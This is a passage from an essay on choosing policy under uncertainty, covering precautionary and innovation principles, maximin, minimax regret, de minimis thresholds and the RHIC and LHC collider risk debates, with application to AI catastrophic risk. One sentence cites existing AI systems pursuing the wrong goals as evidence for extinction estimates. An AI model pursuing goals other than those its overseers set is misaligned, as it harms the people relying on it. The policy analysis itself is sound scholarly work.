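The first version rejects the research and accepts the ban, and the second does the reverse. Both are consistent in Steel's sense, and neither leads to paralysis. Steel says that the details of each case should guide the choice of version, but here choosing a version is the same as choosing between the research and the ban. Efficiency could decide between them only if it took into account the deaths each option risks. On average, the research would lead to 300,000 deaths and the ban to 1,000,000, so the efficient choice would be to allow the research. That calculation is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Steel's requirements remove the contradiction, but they don't settle a choice between two possible catastrophes.

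### Wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing

Since 2013, a group of European companies has promoted an "innovation principle" to complement the precautionary one. It would require EU institutions to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. Some critics see it as an attempt by lobbyists to neutralise precaution. In 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, defended a stronger version, arguing that speculative worries should not delay the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of the super-strong precautionary principle. Each gives one kind of mistake so much weight that nothing can outweigh it.

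The weak versions are compatible, he argues, because each draws attention to a different mistake. A regulator may wrongly block a harmless technology or wrongly allow a harmful one. Kaivanto combines the two using signal detection theory, a method for deciding how to act on an imperfect test. Harmful technologies score higher on the test on average, but the scores overlap, so the regulator has to choose a cutoff and block everything above it. The best cutoff depends on the ratio

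R = (chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) / (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

Each cost is the extra loss from making the wrong decision instead of the right one. The regulator should block the technology if its score is more than R times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a harmless one. The table shows Kaivanto's formula applied to a weak test, in which the average scores of harmless and harmful technologies are one standard deviation apart, and a strong test, in which they are four standard deviations apart.

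| R | Weak test: harmless ones blocked | Weak test: harmful ones blocked | Strong test: harmless ones blocked | Strong test: harmful ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 20% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 2% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 80% |

When R is 1/100 and the test is weak, the regulator will block the technology almost regardless of the result, so there is no point in waiting for it. This is the weak precautionary principle. When R is 100, the same reasoning favours allowing the technology immediately, which is the weak innovation principle. Between these values, the result can change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. A stronger test makes the evidence useful over a much wider range of R.

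If people have no trust in the science, even a small difference in how they see the costs is enough to make some demand a ban and others demand no restrictions. Kaivanto thinks this could explain some of the polarisation over new technologies.

Kaivanto's method also includes the dangers of the precaution itself. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced them with related chemicals. Some of these were toxic to laboratory animals, and they could cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. They also contributed to global warming. In his model, such harms make wrongly blocking CFCs worse and rightly blocking them less beneficial. Both changes raise R and weaken the case for a ban, without necessarily defeating it.

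In the virus example, R is about 3.6, so a regulator with no further evidence should allow the research. A regulator can thus use the model to choose between two possible catastrophes, but only if someone can supply the probabilities and the costs. The costs must also be finite and comparable, so anyone who thinks no benefit could justify the loss of a single species cannot use the model. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will dispute every number.

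He also finds a limit to regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test a product briefly and on a small scale under a regulator's supervision, much like the small experiments that Gans recommends. He thinks his model supports sandboxes for particular uses of AI but not for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their possible uses, let alone the harm from getting each one wrong.

### The case for cost-benefit analysis

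If hard cases are decided with numbers, governments might do better to use numbers from the start. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues for this in American regulation. He would amend Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing new rules, so that agencies apply quantified cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks. A proposal passes this analysis only if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

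He argues in part that a strict precautionary rule leads to bad decisions. He imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Anyone following maximin, which compares only the worst possible results, would reject the drug. Yet even if the defect would harm five million people, the expected number harmed is only 50.

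Maximin often gives no answer. No policy can eliminate the possibility of a terrible pandemic, so maximin cannot rank the policies that would make one less likely. A looser principle tells officials to do something, but it doesn't help them choose among dozens of proposals, some of them incompatible, on a limited budget. Phillips-Robins adds that cost-benefit analysis is so well established in American agencies that an attempt to replace it would probably fail.

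The Wingspread participants complained that cost-benefit analysis gives new products the benefit of the doubt, and some of Phillips-Robins's own evidence supports that complaint. In 2022, he knew of no public regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of reducing pandemics or controlling hostile AI. Some of the models behind the US government's estimate of the damage from carbon emissions left out extreme warming. He thinks agencies should estimate these missing risks, however roughly.

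Rough estimates can be very unstable when extreme results matter most. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide has a 90% chance of causing between two and five degrees of warming, which leaves about a 5% chance of more. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, warming above six degrees is very unlikely. If they have a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is over 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions about risk aversion, a sufficiently fat tail makes the expected loss infinite. Analysts can avoid this by setting a maximum loss, such as the value they place on human extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on that maximum.

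Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to use the numbers as a guide and to explain in words why a policy is sensible, especially when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. His position is closer to the European Commission's than one might expect from the labels, since the Commission also requires officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. They differ more over what happens when the analysis is inconclusive. In the virus example, the research and the ban lead to the same number of expected deaths if the ban's chance of leaving the world defenceless is 0.3% instead of 1%. If experts can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 1%, the calculation doesn't show which option is better, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread Statement, the scientists would have to stop until they could make their case,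 whereas under the strong innovation principle they could continue until someone else made the case against them.

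## How should one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

A burden of proof determines who has to wait while the evidence is missing, but a government can't use it to work out which policy is best. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a policy when nobody knows the probabilities, but these rules give different answers even to very simple problems.

Suppose a new technology will turn out to be either safe or harmful, and nobody can say how likely each outcome is. A government can let developers proceed at full speed, phase the technology in, or ban it.

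| | If it is safe | If it is harmful | Worst result | Greatest regret | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −100 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Phase in | +60 | −10 | −10 | 40 | 25 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

### Four rules for one table

Someone who follows maximin chooses the ban, because its worst result is 0. They would still choose it if the possible harm were 1 and the possible benefit a million.

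Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a result and the best one possible in the same circumstances. If the technology is safe, phasing it in gains 60 instead of 100, a regret of 40. If it is harmful, phasing it in loses 10 where a ban would have lost nothing, a regret of 10. Phasing in therefore has a worst-case regret of 40, compared with 100 for either proceeding or banning, so it is the best choice under this rule.

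An odd weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the others is best. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, a reckless race that would gain 180 or lose 200. The greatest regrets are now 100 for proceeding, 120 for phasing in, 180 for banning and 200 for racing. Proceeding becomes the best choice, although the original three options give the same results as before.

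A third approach is to treat the two possibilities as equally likely, which also favours phasing in. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, notes some survey evidence that people reason this way, but he calls the rule arbitrary. If nobody knows anything about the odds, there is no reason to think they are equal. The result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they list six ways the technology could be harmful and one way it could be safe, and weight all seven equally, phasing in is worth no more than a ban. If they add a seventh kind of harm, the ban is better.

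The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. If the weight on the best result is a, a ban is worth 0, phasing in is worth 60a − 10(1 − a), and proceeding is worth 100a − 100(1 − a). Someone pessimistic enough to set a below 1/7 would therefore ban the technology, someone optimistic enough to set it above about 0.69 would proceed, and anyone in between would phase it in.

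In this table, a person who knew the probability of a safe result and maximized expected value would use the same cut-offs as someone using the Hurwicz rule. Evidence could support that probability, but the Hurwicz weight reflects only how hopeful someone wants to be.

The table also assumes that a ban is perfectly safe. Suppose a plague might arrive that would cause a loss of 100, and only this technology could stop it. If phased adoption is fast enough to stop the plague, the worst result of phasing in is still −10, and maximin favours phasing in over a ban. If only full-speed development is fast enough, phasing in could lose 110, because people might suffer from both the technology and the plague. Proceeding and banning could each lose 100, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. It would favour proceeding if a new estimate put the loss from the plague at 101, and a ban if the estimate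 were 99. Estimates of disasters that have never happened are nowhere near accurate enough to justify such a reversal.

### When does the worst case deserve all the weight?

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin for a limited set of cases. His example, which Sunstein quotes, is a choice between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

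Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. People should follow maximin if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and can hardly accept some of the possible results of the other options. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is already making a rough judgement about its probability.

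In the table, the first and third conditions could easily hold, because nobody knows the odds and a loss of 100 might be intolerable. The second requires people to care little about the difference between 0 and 60 or 100, which is harder to believe the larger a technology's potential benefits are. It might still hold for a rich society, if further wealth adds as little to life as Jones's more concave utility functions imply. It is much less plausible for people in severe poverty, or for a technology that might cure most diseases.

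Gardiner thought that climate change met all three conditions, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees. If governments did everything possible to rule out the worst case, energy prices would almost certainly be far higher, probably causing more unemployment and poverty. He has a similar objection to Gardiner's other example, genetically modified crops, since strict limits could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. These objections are stronger against attempts to eliminate the worst case than against a moderate policy that only makes it less likely, though maximin does not count a lower probability as an improvement.

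If people care very little about the gains they would give up, the rule is almost trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. The choice is difficult when the precaution costs a lot, but then people do care about what they would give up, so Rawls's second condition fails.

Economists objected to Rawls that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Such a person would choose a likely bad result over a near-certainty of great wealth that carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein thinks this objection fails because it relies on probabilities that are unknown by assumption. Milton Friedman denied that there are cases with unknown probabilities, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also calculate probabilities from his two dogs' choices about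 cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds.

### Lost miracles and the case for maximin in AI policy

Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit test that needs no probabilities. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by ruling it out. If a technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million, someone following maximin would ban it. Sunstein would consider allowing it, because the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain.

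His test also accounts for limited budgets. A society might face ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability and ten lesser but still very serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it might spend its whole budget on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for a disaster that is very likely to happen.

He also warns that a precaution may remove the best outcomes, which he calls "miracles", along with the worst. He says that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a good reason to consider every outcome in the table, but a miracle can be as speculative as a catastrophe, and a regulator who discounts one for lack of evidence should discount the other too.

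*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) reaches a more cautious conclusion about AI. It responds to the argument in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Tokson points out that governments have long regulated dangers they could not measure precisely, such as pandemics. He recommends maximin for AI because its future is uncertain and because, by his account of a recent survey, most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or an equally bad outcome.

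He is right that a lack of exact numbers is no reason to do nothing. But his defense of the experts' estimates undermines his argument for maximin. He says experts can draw on evidence such as how existing AI systems have pursued the wrong goals, or how often invasive species have wiped out native ones, and then multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. If those estimates are good enough to guide policy, Rawls's first condition fails and maximin is not needed.

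Caution could still be justified without maximin. Suppose that both losses in the table were ten times larger and the chance of harm were 10%. The expected value would be −10 for proceeding, 44 for phasing in and 0 for a ban. This result supports the kind of policy that Tokson favours, basic safety requirements for advanced AI, better than maximin does, because maximin applied literally to these numbers would require a ban.

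The two lawyers disagree less about policy than about reasoning. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein supported a narrow precautionary principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider what the precautions cost. In 2024, he still thought strong protective measures were reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may then take too many precautions. That position is hard to reconcile with his warning about miracles, and he admits that no simple rule works in the hardest cases.

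### When experts can give a range

Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation. More often, experts can give a range for the probability, such as above 1% but below 5%. People tend to dislike even this partial ignorance, which is called ambiguity aversion.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the classic example in 1961. One urn contains equal numbers of two colours of ball, and another contains the same two colours in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the odds can explain this, because if one colour in the second urn has less than an even chance, the other must have a better than even chance.

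In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility, which fits this behaviour. Under this rule, people calculate each option's expected utility under every probability they think possible, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If they think either colour's share of the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, they treat a bet on either colour as having a 30% chance of winning.

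For the options in the table, the best choice under this rule depends on which probabilities the experts can rule out. If the chance that the technology is safe is between 40% and 90%, the lowest expected values are −20 for proceeding, 18 for phasing in and 0 for a ban, so phasing in is best. If the range is 10% to 90%, the lowest expected value of phasing in falls to −3, so the ban is best. The rule is the same as maximising expected utility when the range is a single probability, and becomes maximin when the experts cannot rule out any probability.

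In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) considers first removing any option that isn't best under at least one of the possible probabilities. Suppose that building a technology would gain 100 if it is safe and lose 100 if it isn't, while refusing it would have the opposite results. A compromise loses 10 either way. If the chance of safety is between 20% and 80%, the compromise has the best guarantee, because each of the other options could have an expected value as low as −60. But the compromise isn't best under any single probability, so this first step removes it. People who consider the compromise sensible insurance will reject the step. Stewart acknowledges that some people would give up some expected benefit for much greater security, but he knows of no precise and coherent version of that view.

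Peterson proved that precautionary rules conflict with other requirements of rational choice. Defenders of these rules replied that his proof assumes too much, because people often cannot compare the probabilities involved, or a lost species with a lost job. In his main results, Stewart drops the assumptions that people can always make these comparisons and finds that the conflict remains.

One of his results applies to rules based only on the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose one policy has a 9% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion, while another has a 1% chance of killing a million and a 9% chance of killing a billion. Each has a 10% chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable under such a rule, even though the first is obviously better.

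The other result applies to a weaker rule: people must reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in a comparable catastrophe. Stewart proves that nobody can follow this rule and also accept even one trade-off of the kind it forbids. This is almost true by definition, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects all such trade-offs, but it does show that appealing to deep uncertainty doesn't remove the conflict.

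The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the best foundation for precaution is an aversion to risk and not to unknown odds. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, people may pay extra attention to worse results even when they know the probabilities exactly. An option with two possible results is worth

worse result + r(p) × (better result − worse result)

Here p is the probability of the better result and r(p) is the weight a person gives it. For an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, r(p) equals p. A cautious person might use p², so that an 80% chance counts as 64%. Given the figures in the table, this person would ban the technology if the chance of safety were below about 38% and proceed only if it were above about 83%. Someone maximising expected value would use cut-offs of 14% and 69%.

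Buchak's weights, unlike concave utility, can make a person cautious even if gains don't lose value as they grow. Two people can also agree about the probabilities and about how good each result would be, but reasonably disagree about whether to proceed if their weights differ. But the theory doesn't specify which weights a government should use for its citizens.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

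All these rules assume that someone has listed the possible outcomes. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that the case for precaution arises when one option is well understood and the other could have consequences nobody has thought of. If most of those consequences are bad, an analysis based only on known risks will overrate the unfamiliar option.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, turn this into a calculation. They add a catch-all possibility, roughly "none of the above", to the list. Each possibility then gets a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, so people can take the catch-all more seriously without taking anything else less seriously.

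They multiply each regret by this number before finding the greatest. Suppose that both results in the table get a 1 and the catch-all gets m. In an unlisted surprise, a ban would be best, phasing in might be up to 200 worse, and proceeding up to 400 worse. The greatest weighted regret of phasing in is then 40 or 200m, whichever is larger. For a ban it is still 100, so the ban becomes the best choice once m is above 0.5.

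The answer depends on the assumption that surprises favour the ban. If an unlisted surprise could just as easily make the technology 200 better than the ban, the ban would risk at least as much regret as phasing in does, and the extra argument for it would disappear. Whether surprises tend to be unpleasant is a factual question, and the answer may differ between technologies. Dominitz and Manski also admit that people may struggle to put a number on a possibility they cannot describe, and they plan to study whether decision makers can do it.

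The same method doesn't work for maximin. If every listed result is positive, multiplying the result of an impossible event by 0 gives 0, which is lower than all the others. The impossible event then becomes the worst case for every option, so maximin ranks all the options equally.

Manski and two colleagues had earlier applied minimax regret to climate policy, assuming that one of six climate models was correct. Dominitz and Manski now think this work was too optimistic if warming might exceed every existing model's forecast. In that case, the policies that cut emissions quickly may be the safe options.

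Another response is to make the list of possible harms longer. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare advanced AI with new medicines. A drug regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to measure it. With AI, nobody can fully list the kinds of harm, and analysts tend to expect only the kinds that have already happened.

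Under one proposal, a group would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would then repeat the process. American terrorism insurance already includes something similar. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive.

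Carpenter and colleagues think this process would also reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give implausible stories a low probability. That depends on how well the underwriters can estimate the probability of events that have never happened. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, and separating the writers from the underwriters only partly protects against this. The method is more reliable for discovering dangers than for measuring them, and it will always miss some possibilities.

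### Does ignorance favour going ahead?

The economist Tyler Cowen draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. In a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a truly radical technology, just as nobody foresaw at the start what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. He considered extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other specific future people might imagine. He also thought that people who argue about the distant future for long enough tend to become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society adjusts to change.

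Alexander answered a few days later on Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a gigantic alien spaceship approaching the Earth, he argued, nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. He added that someone who knew nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%, so anyone who puts the danger from AI much lower must have a reason other than ignorance.

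Alexander is right that ignorance alone doesn't make a technology safe. But his 50% comes from applying the equal-odds rule to a single yes-or-no question, so it has the same weakness. Applying the rule to ten possible futures, only one of which is extinction, would give 10%. Cowen could reasonably reply that we learn nothing about AI from either figure.

The charge of fallacy does not address another part of Cowen's argument. He anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely, and answered that staying on the ground is impossible. He believed that the unusual stability of recent decades, which rested on American power and slow technological change, was ending anyway, so people would face radical uncertainty with or without AI. In his view, they might as well have AI's benefits, including help against other dangers.

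In terms of the table, Cowen denies that a ban gives 0 whether the technology is safe or harmful. If a ban instead gives −50 in both cases, maximin favours phasing in, as minimax regret and equal odds already did, and the case for a ban is much weaker. But proceeding at full speed still beats phasing in only if the good result gets a weight of more than 0.69. To justify full speed, Cowen would need a reason to think that a good result is likely or that phasing in is impossible.

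## How small must a chance of catastrophe be before it can be ignored?

Every new technology, even a new kind of oven, could conceivably cause a disaster, so a regulator who acted on mere possibility would have to ban everything. Any workable form of caution therefore needs a way to decide which dangers are remote enough to ignore.

### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest rule is to choose a probability and ignore every risk below it. Lawyers call such a risk *de minimis*, after the maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian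 Kent (2003) could find no calculation behind this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up.

Even a carefully chosen threshold is easy to evade. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developers divide it into 1,000 stages and seek approval for each one separately, each stage passes because its risk is only about 1 in 10 million, even though the project's total risk is unchanged.

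Dividing a risk among people has a similar effect. If a lottery will kill one person out of ten million, each person's risk is below the threshold, although one death is certain. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that a threshold either leads people to ignore things they shouldn't, even a person's certain death, or is unusable by ordinary people with limited information. Adding all the risks together would keep a large risk from falling below the threshold when it is divided, but somebody would have to know the total, and small risks accumulate until they pass any threshold. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports that two critics, Aven and Seif, still find the principle useful in practice. Practical usefulness is a fair defence of a rule of thumb for everyday risks, but a weak one when the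 developer decides how to divide the project.

A different approach is to ignore far-fetched dangers, whatever their exact probability. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, holds that people should first ask whether there are good grounds to consider the harm a realistic possibility. Only if there are should they follow a second rule, that the greater the harm, the less evidence they need before they act. He thinks the fear that 5G phone networks will damage people's health fails the first test, so the severity of the imagined damage doesn't matter.

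Evidence that a danger is realistic might include a well-understood mechanism, independent lines of research, agreement among experts or a similar event in the past. A new technology may have none of these, whether or not it is dangerous. Hopster accepts that the boundary may be vague but points out that there are clear cases on either side. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) also replaces the numerical threshold, with a test of how abnormal the harm would be. This test has a similar weakness, because nobody yet knows what is normal for a new technology.

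Carter and Peterson raise a further problem, about doubtful evidence, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of a flood, but there is only an even chance that the model is sound. Multiplying the two gives 5%, so poor evidence makes the flood easier to ignore, even though it seems that poor evidence should make people more careful. Hopster defends multiplication as long as people apply it to one fixed outcome, the worst realistic one. If that outcome is a two-metre rise in the North Sea, weaker evidence for it is a reason to worry about it less.

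The third approach is to compare expected losses with no cut-off. Splitting a risk into smaller ones makes no difference, because their expected losses add up to the same total. But tiny chances of enormous harms can then outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 8 deaths. Kent roughly estimates that the Earth's destruction would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. If each of those counts as a death, the same chance is as bad as 100 million deaths, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance is as bad as 100,000. A decision about a project could depend on whether its risk was one in a trillion or one in a quintillion, and nobody can tell these apart.

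*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers the worry that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. It answers that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. This is sensible, but it means that estimating expected loss also requires judging which dangers have a plausible mechanism, as Hopster's test does.

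### What the Brookhaven bounds meant

Physicists faced this problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible, but mentioned that the collider might produce strangelets. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes the irony that his attempt to reassure people about black holes seems to have started the fear of strangelets.

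Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract an atomic nucleus, absorb it and grow, and might eventually consume the Earth. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for such a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, those lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely and concluded that theory firmly excluded a catastrophe.

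They also noted that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) identified a possible gap in this argument. A strangelet created by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon's surface at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, whereas one from a collider might move slowly enough to survive. The paper therefore examined collisions between cosmic rays in space, which can also produce slow particles. Dangerous strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see few supernovae, which limits how often this can happen.

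Kent multiplied the resulting limits on the risk by a world population of 6 billion. The table gives the results for RHIC's planned ten years.

| Calculation | Highest risk consistent with the evidence | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
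| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. But he thinks a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead knowing that the risk was that high. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and a risk-averse society should consider a chance of killing everyone at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same. De Rújula called it "absurd" to calculate expected deaths by multiplying the probability by the world's population.

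Dar and colleagues called their limit "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At the highest risk they allowed, however, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the reviewers wrote that a risk of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected, and in the revised version they explicitly declined to say what risk is acceptable. They relied mainly on the theoretical arguments, which Kent did not dispute.

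Kent took his own standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it is below one in a million a year. A typical accident of this kind might kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require the risk of that to be far below 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a quadrillion) a year. If future lives count too, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

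Kent's answer depends heavily on which existing policy he uses for comparison. His simpler test, that expected deaths should be well below one, limits the chance of catastrophe to 1.6 in 10 billion for the whole experiment, which is more than 10,000 times looser than the nuclear standard. He also concedes that people could weigh the benefits of research against the risk. He is less sympathetic to the "asteroid test", which accepts any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. He objects that a natural risk doesn't justify adding an artificial one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not be excused on the grounds that everyone dies eventually.

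He responds to the objection that his standard would stop all progress by saying that nobody had seriously tried to meet it. He argues that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have lowered the limits for RHIC considerably. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone could ever demonstrate a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

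Later reviews were even more confident. In 2003, a panel found no basis for any conceivable threat from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) confirmed this. It calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. It also used data from several years of RHIC collisions, which were so hot that looking for a strangelet in them was like looking for an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC would be even less likely to make one.

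Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety argument gives the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

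Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. Hopster's multiplication includes only the first half of this formula, so it is unsafe for arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely.

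Estimating a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. According to one analysis of medical journals, between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

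Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their upper limit on the risk of catastrophe from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

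The weak point in the calculation is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because nobody has data on it. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the danger real, and the collider debate gives some reason to choose a low figure. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected a mistake in an earlier argument, their new limit on the risk was lower than the old one. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for dismissing black holes, but physicists had other arguments that black holes would be harmless. Ord and colleagues accept that a very low figure might be justifiable for the LHC, but they think the safety report alone did not justify one.

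The best protection against a flawed argument is to have several independent ones. Physicists argued that any black holes from the LHC would evaporate, that stable ones would probably carry an electric charge and so would already have accumulated inside the Earth, and that neutral ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If five fully independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all five were flawed would be 10⁻¹⁵. In practice, arguments about the same danger usually share some assumptions. Kent notes that even the limits from the Moon and the stars depend partly on theory.

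Both colliders went on to run for years without a disaster, but survival is weak evidence about risks this small.

### Do high stakes lower the bar?

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously in public debate. Criminal courts place the burden of proof on the prosecution because they treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price similarly thinks that when the danger is extinction, the heavier burden should fall on those who want to dismiss it.

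Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI was already causing. He argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the warnings of leading AI scientists with the certainty that the stakes require. He says they should have asked how likely they were to be wrong, a question that Ord and colleagues also want safety reports to address. Price does not claim that AI will cause extinction.

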